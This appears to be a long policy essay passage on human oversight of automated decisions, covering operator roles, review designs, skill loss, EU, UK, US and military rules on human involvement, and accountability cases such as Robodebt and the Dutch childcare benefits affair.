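A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and stopping the machine doesn't count as a different result. Iron Dome's operator is in the loop because nothing fires without a command, but an operator who can only approve or withhold a recommended launch is doing trivial monitoring. The crowd managers in Emmen, who received a density figure and chose the measures themselves, performed an endpoint action. "Trivial" is a mathematical label here, not a measure of importance. Withholding approval for an air strike can save a family, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that a power to stop may be crucial for safety.

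Each arrangement has weaknesses. An operator who only monitors the system is prone to automation bias and fatigue, and may lack the courage to halt a process that everyone else trusts. Faults in the software can also go unexamined.

An endpoint action concentrates the risk in one moment, when an unclear output, a late notification or one person's prejudice can spoil the decision. At the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms past AI scanners that flagged visitors for a manual search. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been tired and may have stopped trusting scanners that kept flagging harmless people.

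When an operator interacts with a system over many rounds, tiredness and small biases can accumulate, and the system may adapt to the operator in unwanted ways. A long exchange can also make the operator seem to be in control even if none of their answers changed anything important.

The mathematical classification doesn't account for what people can manage. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, options, even though an operator could never use a list that long. The classification also doesn't depend on whether she knows enough to answer well, so someone who picks one of six evacuation routes blindly is still performing an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues therefore want designers to consider the type of arrangement together with the ways it can fail.

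They also claim that more human involvement unavoidably makes it harder to explain how a result came about and who was responsible. They show that the number of possible paths grows, but a log still records the path that the operator and the machine took. If the software stays the same, an engineer can change one of the operator's answers, run it again and see whether the result changes. But the rerun can't show how the operator would then have answered the later questions, so the difficulty is real, though it may be smaller than they suggest.

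In crowd management, a continuing exchange may be too slow once people are pushing against a barrier. It fits better in the weeks beforehand, when operators and engineers can work through maps, thresholds and past events together. During the event, the operator may need only a short list of measures and a reliable stop.

### Whether the usual remedies work

One popular remedy is to have the operator record her own view before she sees the system's. The EDPS suggests this for decisions that aren't urgent, and SNCF had a similar aim when it wanted to withhold the reason for an alert. A trial with 70 American physicians compared this order with the reverse. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a version of GPT-4 either analysed the case first or waited for the doctor's assessment, and then set out where the two agreed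 and disagreed. Life.hu's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026) gives average scores of 85 percent when the AI went first, 82 percent when the doctor did, and 75 percent for doctors who used conventional sources.

Judging first brought no visible gain in the trial, and with so few doctors the three-point gap may be chance. An average score also doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors caught. Judging first could help them catch more and still lower the average if they clung to their own wrong answers. The doctors worked on written cases about single patients, so the trial is weak evidence about crowds, but it is a reason to test the method before relying on it. Judging first also takes time, which an operator may have at 115 seconds per alert but not at 58.

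Showing reasons has mixed results too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which explanations of wrong AI answers reduced accuracy by about 21 percent. Physicians' accuracy held steady, but medical students deferred more to the wrong advice than experienced doctors did. But the EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation.

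It probably matters whether the operator can check the reasons the system gives. "The crowd's behaviour suggests rising pressure" sounds convincing but gives her nothing to check. If the system reports "About 520 people on 100 square metres, from camera 14, last calibrated on Tuesday", she can look at camera 14 and count the people in one corner of the picture. A deployer can compare the two kinds of reason on cases where the system is wrong, because an explanation that only makes people agree more will look helpful whenever the system is right.

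Seeding known errors is more promising because it measures how often the operator catches errors and also keeps her alert. Airports use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The transport authority could add ten false alerts a day, about 1 percent more work. If operators caught 40 of the 50 false alerts added over five days, their true catch rate would probably be between 67 and 89 percent, a rough but useful estimate.

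If the authority plants the same false alert in the Docks and on the Hill, it can also find out whether operators correct the system more readily for one district. The software must reveal each test before an order goes out, so that police are not sent into a square for a crush that isn't happening. The results may overstate how well operators catch errors, because operators look harder when they expect tests and engineers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

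Whether a second reviewer improves decisions depends on the rule for settling disagreements. Suppose software gets 100 of 10,000 outputs wrong, and the operator, as in the combined-error formula, catches 40 percent of the wrong outputs and overturns 1 percent of the right ones. The second reviewer has the same rates, and the two make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Wrong outputs let through | Right outputs overturned | Total errors |
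|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 60 | 99 | 159 |
| Two reviewers, either can refuse | 36 | 197 | 233 |
| Two reviewers, both must refuse | 84 | 1 | 85 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree to overturn an output gives the fewest errors. But if letting a wrong output through does ten times as much harm as overturning a right one, letting either reviewer overturn an output alone is best. The second rule would suit air strikes better than evacuation warnings.

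Reviewers are rarely independent. The EDPS distinguishes between a second person who checks the first one's decision and two people who judge at the same time without seeing each other's answers. Judging separately prevents the second person from simply agreeing with the first, but both can still be looking at the same frozen picture. With four operators and 1,000 alerts, reviewing everything twice also cuts the time for each review to about 58 seconds, as doubling the alerts would. And if only refusals need a second signature, as for the mandatory cases in Allegheny County, accepting the system's output becomes easier than questioning it.

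### Losing the skill to disagree

An operator who starts with everything she needs may lose some of it over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves and ask the user to approve some of them. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will follow its plan.

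Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper brings together other people's research, much of it on writing and programming, so it is better evidence that the danger is plausible than of how fast a crowd manager would lose her skill. *AI as Teammate (2026)*, which is about medical training, explains that each act of delegation may be reasonable, but together they wear the skill away. According to the paper, this loss is easy to detect because people do worse in assessments that used to show their competence.

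Colonoscopy studies offer mixed evidence on whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. Life.hu describes a Polish study of 1,443 examinations in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent before their clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards, though the researchers could not show that AI had caused the drop. A Norwegian study in 2026 followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and found no significant change in their unaided performance. Skill loss therefore seems possible but not inevitable, so a deployer has to measure it in its own staff.

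It could test operators without the software before they start using it and every year afterwards. *AI as Teammate* considers lost skill the most straightforward failure to repair, at least in principle, by bringing back the practice that the software replaced. For a crowd manager, that could mean regular shifts without density figures, and recordings of dangerous crowds, since quiet shifts offer little practice in recognising a crush. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating staff to protect their attention. New recruits who have never judged a crowd unaided need more than this, because they have no skill to recover.

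Tired operators who approve outputs carelessly can also make the system worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals may train the next version to repeat the same mistakes. Software that doesn't change during use, like that in the French cameras, avoids this problem unless the developer later trains a new version on the operators' decisions.

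Skill loss also complicates the test for ending human review. A deployer that compares the system alone with the system and operator together may find, after some years, that the operator no longer improves the results. The operator's skills may have declined, so the deployer should check for this before concluding that the system is good enough to use without review.

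## What the law counts as a human decision

Most legal tests require less of an operator than good oversight does, so she may satisfy the law even if she lacks the time, information or freedom to disagree with a system. The tests also differ in when a person must be involved. Under European data protection law, a decision counts as human only if a person takes part in the decision itself, whereas a commander can satisfy the American rule on autonomous weapons before the weapon has found a target.

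Two earlier cases show the differences. In one, the operator with the frozen camera picture had a minute to respond to a density alert and ordered the police to disperse the crowd. In the other, an investigator opens the file of each person on a list of 5,750 benefit claimants, 800 of whom have committed fraud, and decides whether to stop the payments.

### Decisions based "solely" on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene,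 give their point of view and contest the decision.

Because the law covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organization might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software decides. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 guidance, which says the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case against Uber, which had removed drivers from its app after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

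Later that year the Court of Justice of the EU decided a harder case, in which the person and the software were at different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

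The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling therefore puts more weight on how much the person's answer depended on the score than on whether a person was present.

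The same reasoning could apply to the benefit list, although SCHUFA concerned private contracts. Suppose the investigator stops payments in 5,500 of the 5,750 listed cases. Since only 800 of those claimants have committed fraud, the investigator is plainly drawing strongly on the list, and the listing looks like the real decision. If the investigator reads the files and stops payments in 900 cases, it is much harder to argue that the listing was the decision.

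Even if the investigator is careful, the software alone selects whom to investigate, so the legal question is whether being listed affects a claimant significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A listing that leads only to a quick look at the file probably does not. If the agency suspends payments while it investigates, a claimant may be unable to pay the rent, and the listing itself could fall under the article.

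The GDPR does not cover police work against crime and threats to public security. A separate directive does, and its Article 11 similarly bars purely automated decisions with adverse legal or significant effects unless a law authorises them with safeguards. The operator in the square had authority to refuse the alert but no data other than the alert itself. A court that applied the 2018 guidance to her could well conclude that her order was in effect purely automated, but it would first have to accept that an order to a crowd is a decision about each person in it.

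### What the AI Act requires of the person

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires the company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and halt the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

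Article 14 does not require anyone to use these abilities. An overseer who understands the system perfectly and always follows its output could satisfy every point. The article is therefore meant to ensure that a human could have made a different decision. It doesn't settle whether a human made a particular decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR is meant to do.

Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This duty covers the Polish employment offices where managers forbade overrides, because an adviser who may not override has no authority. It less clearly covers a shift with 58 seconds per alert. "Necessary support" could include enough colleagues to do the work, but the Act sets no minimum time.

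Some of the abilities are easy to check and others are not. An inspector can press the stop button, but it is harder to check whether a tired operator remains aware of her tendency to trust the machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle. A provider might meet the awareness requirement with a warning on the screen, but a warning is weak evidence that oversight works. When the Joint Research Centre warned recruiters and lenders about a biased AI, they followed the AI just as often as before.

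Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities, the most likely users of such systems, by declaring the double check disproportionate.

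Article 14 and the other high-risk rules do not apply yet, so an agency in December 2026 cannot breach Article 14. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement, employment and education, according to the National Law Review. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new date for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules as 2 August 2028. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already on the market when the rules began to apply.

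The Act also applies these duties only to high-risk uses, most of which it lists in an annex. The annex includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The benefit software is probably covered. Its provider might claim the Act's exemption for some preparatory tasks by arguing that the software only prepares work for an investigator, but that exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

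Density software fits the annex much less easily, because it doesn't identify anyone, assess anyone's risk of offending or decide on benefits. Unless it falls under another heading, such as the dispatch of emergency services, none of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 would apply to it. The law would then require a trained overseer with a stop button for the claimants, but let the city choose whether to provide one for the people on the steps of the square.

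### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

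The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets a minister do so by regulation. In guidance on AI written for the earlier law, the data protection regulator had already said that reviewers should weigh and interpret each recommendation, consider factors beyond it, and have the authority and competence to go against it, rather than apply recommendations routinely. The investigator who reads the claimant's letters and bank records would meet this standard, but the operator in the square would struggle to, because the frozen picture left her with nothing to weigh.

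Failing the test now has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. A British organisation may take most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In effect, the human involvement can come after the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as the health records behind a disability benefit.

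For a claimant, a right to human intervention after a decision can be a reasonable substitute for human review beforehand, if the intervention comes before the rent is due. It would help someone like Catherine Taylor, who was wrongly refused housing assistance, more than a hurried reviewer at the start. The Act has parallel rules for the police, but nobody can usefully contest a dispersal order a week later, and intervention at that point does little for someone who broke a hip while leaving.

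### California and the American federal agencies

Of these laws, California's privacy rules define human involvement most precisely. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

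The definition leaves out several things an operator needs, such as enough time and protection from reprisal. A manager with two minutes per case may review every document only superficially, and an employee with full authority may expect trouble if she uses it. Businesses also have an incentive to appoint someone who only just qualifies, because meeting the definition exempts their system from the rules that would otherwise give people advance notice and the right to opt out.

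Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about loans, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply only to businesses, so police forces and benefits agencies don't have to follow them. They would apply to a lender that produced the list of 5,750 names to decide who loses a credit line, but not to a stadium company that used software to empty a stand, because that is not one of the significant decisions covered.

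In September 2026 California also adopted a law on employers that use AI alone to fire workers. A ban on decisions made by AI alone has the same weakness as the word "solely". A manager who approves 40 dismissals in ten minutes has taken some part in the decisions, and a court has to decide whether that part is enough.

Federal agencies follow guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. "Principal basis" is closer to the SCHUFA test than to "solely", because an output can be the principal basis for a decision that a person formally makes.

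The Department of Homeland Security combines both tests. Its directive bars staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits, and requires them to provide human oversight for every high-impact use of AI. But a revision described in MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons.

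This directive would forbid stopping a claimant's payments on the score alone, because that would be a denial of benefits, but it would not forbid putting her on the list. The prohibition doesn't cover a dispersal order, which is neither an arrest nor a penalty, so how the directive treats the order depends on whether the density alert was a principal basis for it. The alert was the only basis, since the camera was frozen and the stewards were silent.

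### Human judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous weapons that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. This sounds as if an operator must decide, but the government had explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible and can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

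The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that judgement in this sense requires a person to assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon, and determine that its use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon can then operate autonomously, without the person approving each attack. The primer adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

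If a city adopted the same approach, the human decision about the square might be the mayor's choice, on the afternoon of a football match, to let the system order evacuations until midnight. The mayor would need to know the square, the expected crowd and the system's limits, but nobody would have to look at the alert. For the benefit list, the manager who approved the threshold would count as the human decision-maker. This places the decision where much of the control over a group lies, but nobody has to notice when conditions change at nine o'clock.

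NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon official saying in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is a stronger commitment than the directive contains. The same report describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April but did not publish. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", which puts the human on the loop. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may also require completely autonomous systems. The official was describing present practice, so the statement doesn't contradict the doctrine's account of a possible future, but the directive would permit either.

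The directive's January 2023 wording is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how he would limit them if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

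Congress considered setting rules of its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's draft defence bill was more specific than the House version, which left more to the Pentagon. It was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law. Until a statute defines the role humans must play, the department that wants to use the weapons can also change that requirement, which was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

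No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general law of war applies to them. The obvious place for one is the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, which already has protocols on mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Working drafts from 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the one campaigners prefer, "control", and does not specify how much of either is needed.

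The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. That majority could not decide the matter in Geneva because the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

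The Red Cross still wants a treaty that includes the two bans it proposed in 2021 and restricts other autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would set some limits that apply however accurate a weapon is. If the experts decide to require only context-appropriate judgement, each army could keep deciding for itself how much judgement a context requires.

### Whether better software would end the requirement

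No law or policy compared here sets an error rate below which a human is no longer required. But they may not all require a human on principle, since lawmakers and policymakers can relax the human role in other ways, and a requirement with no performance test may still rest on a fear of errors.

| Rule | What good performance changes | What else can relax the human role |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nothing | A contract, an authorising law or explicit consent |
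| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Nothing directly, but the amount of oversight depends on the risk | For the two-person check, a law that finds it disproportionate |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Nothing | For most data, safeguards after the decision; regulations can also define "meaningful" |
| California privacy rules | In hiring, a tool that works and does not unlawfully discriminate can remove the right to opt out | Notice and a right to opt out, or to appeal to a human |
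| US guidance for federal agencies | Nothing directly, because testing is a separate duty | A waiver by the agency's chief AI officer |
| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing directly, because reliability is a separate requirement | A broad reading of "appropriate", or a revision |

Article 22 is the closest to a fixed rule. Even a perfectly accurate credit score would be an automated decision, and the applicant would have the right to human involvement unless an exception applied. The exceptions depend on permission, so a parliament can authorise full automation without showing that the software performs well, as long as it provides safeguards.

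The AI Act would require human oversight even if that oversight stopped serving its stated purpose. The article's text, as given in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If an operator overturned more right outputs than wrong ones, her review would add to those risks. The provider would still have to make oversight possible, because no clause exempts a system that outperforms its overseer. But the Act requires oversight to be commensurate with the risk and the context, so a deployer with good evidence could argue for lighter review, such as monitoring totals and checking a sample.

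California's exception for hiring comes closest to a rule that depends on how well the technology performs. A business can refuse an applicant's request to opt out if it uses the technology only to assess her ability to do the work and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules don't set a standard for "works", so a tool slightly better than chance and a very good one might both qualify.

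According to the Department of Defense's summary, Directive 3000.09 sets demonstrated reliability under realistic conditions and human judgement as separate requirements. Even a weapon that never missed would therefore need a commander to decide to use it. The directive does not specify how much judgement is required.

The annual review makes the directive look more like a temporary limit, because the review's stated purpose is to keep pace with what AI can do. The department that will use the weapons is responsible for the review, and there is no published test of how reliable a weapon must be before the human role shrinks. A reviewer could reduce that role because models had improved, an enemy had become faster, or the politics had changed, and the order does not require the same evidence for each.

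### Rights that need an individual decision

Several thousand people may have been in the square when the operator gave her order. Under Article 11 of the police directive, each would have to show that the software processed their personal data and that the order was a decision about them. The camera may have recorded their faces, but the software produced only a number. A lawyer could argue that the order was a decision about each person present because it had legal effects for all of them, but a court might instead see it as a decision about the square.

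The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has the same limit. When a deployer bases a decision about a person on a high-risk system's output, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. A claimant who loses her benefit this way can use the right, but if density software is not high-risk, nobody in the crowd can, even if the evacuation seriously injured them.

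A district is in a worse position. If software sends 14 of 20 patrols to the Docks, the plan changes no resident's legal position and contains no names. An officer then decides for himself whom to stop, so the stop counts as a human decision under every test. But the 720 additional fruitless stops a year come from the plan, and no resident receives a decision about it that they could contest.

Other rules can cover cases these rights miss because they regulate the system or the policy. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess in advance how certain high-risk systems will affect people's rights. The assessment must cover which groups the system is likely to affect and how humans will oversee it. The French law on crowd cameras limits what the software may do with an alert, regardless of who is on camera. Neither gives a resident a personal right to a human decision, but both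 apply even when no one receives a decision letter.

In 2020, civil society groups won a challenge to a whole Dutch policy without showing that any particular file had lacked a human decision. The government had used a system called SyRI to link data on residents, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods, and flag those it rated more likely to commit benefit fraud. A flag could only lead to an investigation by a person, but a court in The Hague found that it still had a significant effect on someone's private life. The court left open whether Article 22 applied and struck down the legislation under the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because the public could not find out how the system worked.

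England's Court of Appeal reached a related result the same year in a case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force pointed out that officers checked every match before acting on it. The court held that these checks did not satisfy the force's duty to consider equality, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces, and the force had never properly investigated whether the software was biased by race or sex. That duty covers everyone who walks past the camera, so officers cannot meet it by reviewing matches one at a time.

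## Who has to answer when the decision was wrong

Organisations such as South Wales Police often answer questions about a system by pointing to the people who check its output. How much those people can explain depends on which decisions they made themselves and which others had already made.

### The operator in front of a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain its conduct, the forum asks questions and judges the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

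For someone to be accountable, consequences need only be possible, and they can come from outside the body asking the questions. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but they can expose a failure so that parliament puts pressure on the minister. Openness alone isn't accountability, because a city could publish every alert its crowd software produces without anyone having to answer questions about them.

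Superiors or a court could summon the operator who ordered the police to disperse a half-empty square because of a displaced camera. She could explain that she had one minute and no way to check the alert. They could then judge her order and perhaps dismiss her, so for the order itself she fits Bovens's account.

The operator is poorly placed to answer for anything beyond her own conduct. If a councillor asks why nobody noticed the displaced camera, or why the threshold was 5 people per square metre, she can't justify the answer because neither was her doing. But her employer can still dismiss her for the result, even when she can explain very little of what led to it.

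She may also have to answer to several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Her manager may ask whether she followed instructions, while a court asks whether the order was lawful and residents ask why it happened at all. Showing that she followed instructions may satisfy her manager but not the court.

### Many hands

The forum has the opposite difficulty, which Bovens and others call the problem of many hands. Many people work on a policy before it takes effect, and some of them leave before anyone sees how it works. Bovens describes the result as an interplay between "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In the square, the engineer who calibrated the camera may have moved to another firm, and the one-minute rule may come from a manual that nobody remembers writing.

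Bovens lists four ways a forum can decide whom to hold to account. It can hold the whole organisation to account, without having to work out who did what. It can start with the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates internally. It can hold any one member answerable for everything, although Bovens thinks this suits only small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. He considers this last option the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to find out what everyone contributed.

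Existing rules use versions of these strategies. In Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, officials answer to a minister, who answers to parliament for things the minister may never have seen. This applies whether a civil servant or a program did the work. Parliament always has someone to question, but the minister may know little about the software and may resign over something unrelated to their own actions.

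Public law also limits how far officials can delegate discretion that a statute gives them. In 1970 an English court quashed a planning minister's refusal to let a company extract gravel, because his policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected had in effect left the decision to that minister. By the same reasoning, a mayor who clears the square whenever the software raises an alert may have handed the decision to whoever chose the threshold. She could adopt the threshold as her own policy, which English law allows if she remains willing to consider exceptions.

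Under employers' liability, the person who broke a hip in the square might be able to claim compensation from the city, which can pay more than an operator can. But the rule usually requires the employee to have done something wrong. If the operator's order was reasonable, the injured person may have to show that the city itself was careless, for instance by leaving the camera unchecked.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The rule requires a subordinate who committed a crime, so it is hard to apply to a weapon that goes wrong by itself. It is easier to apply when humans review the targets. If soldiers committed war crimes by approving targets they had barely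 looked at, a commander who knew how they worked and let them continue could be guilty too.

No such criminal rule covers the manager of a crowd control room, but the standard is still useful. A manager who knows that operators approve alerts in ten seconds and does nothing should have to explain why, no matter who pressed the button.

### Robodebt: debts that nobody checked

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

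The software correctly applied a faulty rule. The scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from January to June, then lost her job and claimed benefits until December. The scheme would assign her A$1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those for which she had truthfully reported nothing, and calculate that she owed money.

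According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the agency had used algorithms before, but Robodebt differed in its lack of human oversight. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* states that debt notices went out without any human checks, while the EDPS says that staff did process them, though often without a proper review. On either account, few people wrongly charged could have found an official who had looked at their payslips and concluded that they owed the money.

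Restoring the checks would have helped the student if an official had asked for those payslips, but not if the official had to apply the same averaging rule, because the debt would still have been unlawful with an official's signature on it. The important decisions came earlier. According to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, officials at the Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015.

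The Federal Court ruled Robodebt unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion the following year. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that it was "neither fair nor legal". The commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, and five of them also to the public service commissioner, who can start disciplinary proceedings.

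In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate the Robodebt referrals, partly because it "cannot grant a remedy or impose a sanction" (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*). Its inspector later found maladministration and misconduct in how it had reached that decision, according to an opinion piece in Independent Australia, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*. A new investigation began in April 2025.

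On 11 March 2026, the NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials of another department who were preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. The NACC cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

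A minister can be honest and cleared of corruption, and still be responsible to parliament for a bad scheme. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the NACC attributed Morrison's failure to realise that his advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The Royal Commission had judged him more harshly. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the NACC's findings and said they cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

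The personal consequences were light. Withnell and Wilson had already retired, and the NACC found "insufficient admissible evidence" for the alleged offences, according to The Point (2026). The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that by mid-2024 the public service commissioner had found that four serving and three former public servants had breached their obligations, with seven investigations still open. Possible sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion.

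In 2017 the agency took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the decision not to press charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). She did get some of what Bovens describes, since investigators questioned senior people, judged them and published their reasons. But this took more than ten years from the first debts, and the NACC held its hearings in private.

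### The Dutch benefits affair: staff who could not see why

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and can reclaim it later. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk model and sent those with the highest scores to staff for a manual check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these staff received no information about why an application had scored high. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory in 2020.

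Officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who had failed to pay or document a small part of the childcare costs themselves, so a minor mistake could leave parents tens of thousands of euros in debt. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims of the wider affair.

The model was only one cause. The tax administration also made group decisions that needed no algorithm, such as stopping benefits for whole groups of families because it suspected the agency that arranged their childminders. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the administration's treatment of 232 such families.

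A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It criticised the tax administration and ministers, but also parliament, which had passed the strict law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh reading of it for years. A staff member who saw every factor behind a score might have challenged the use of nationality, but would still have worked under that reading of the law.

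Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, won the election two months later and formed another government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution, a rule Bovens described in 2007. The data protection authority fined the tax administration, so the fine came out of public money.

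Often nobody had looked at an Australian claimant's case, while a Dutch parent might have reached an official who had looked at the case but didn't know why it had been selected. Neither could get an explanation from the person nearest to the decision. When inquiries eventually found an explanation, it came mostly from people several levels higher.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame for a wrong decision often stays with the people lowest in the organisation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator, despite having only limited control, takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

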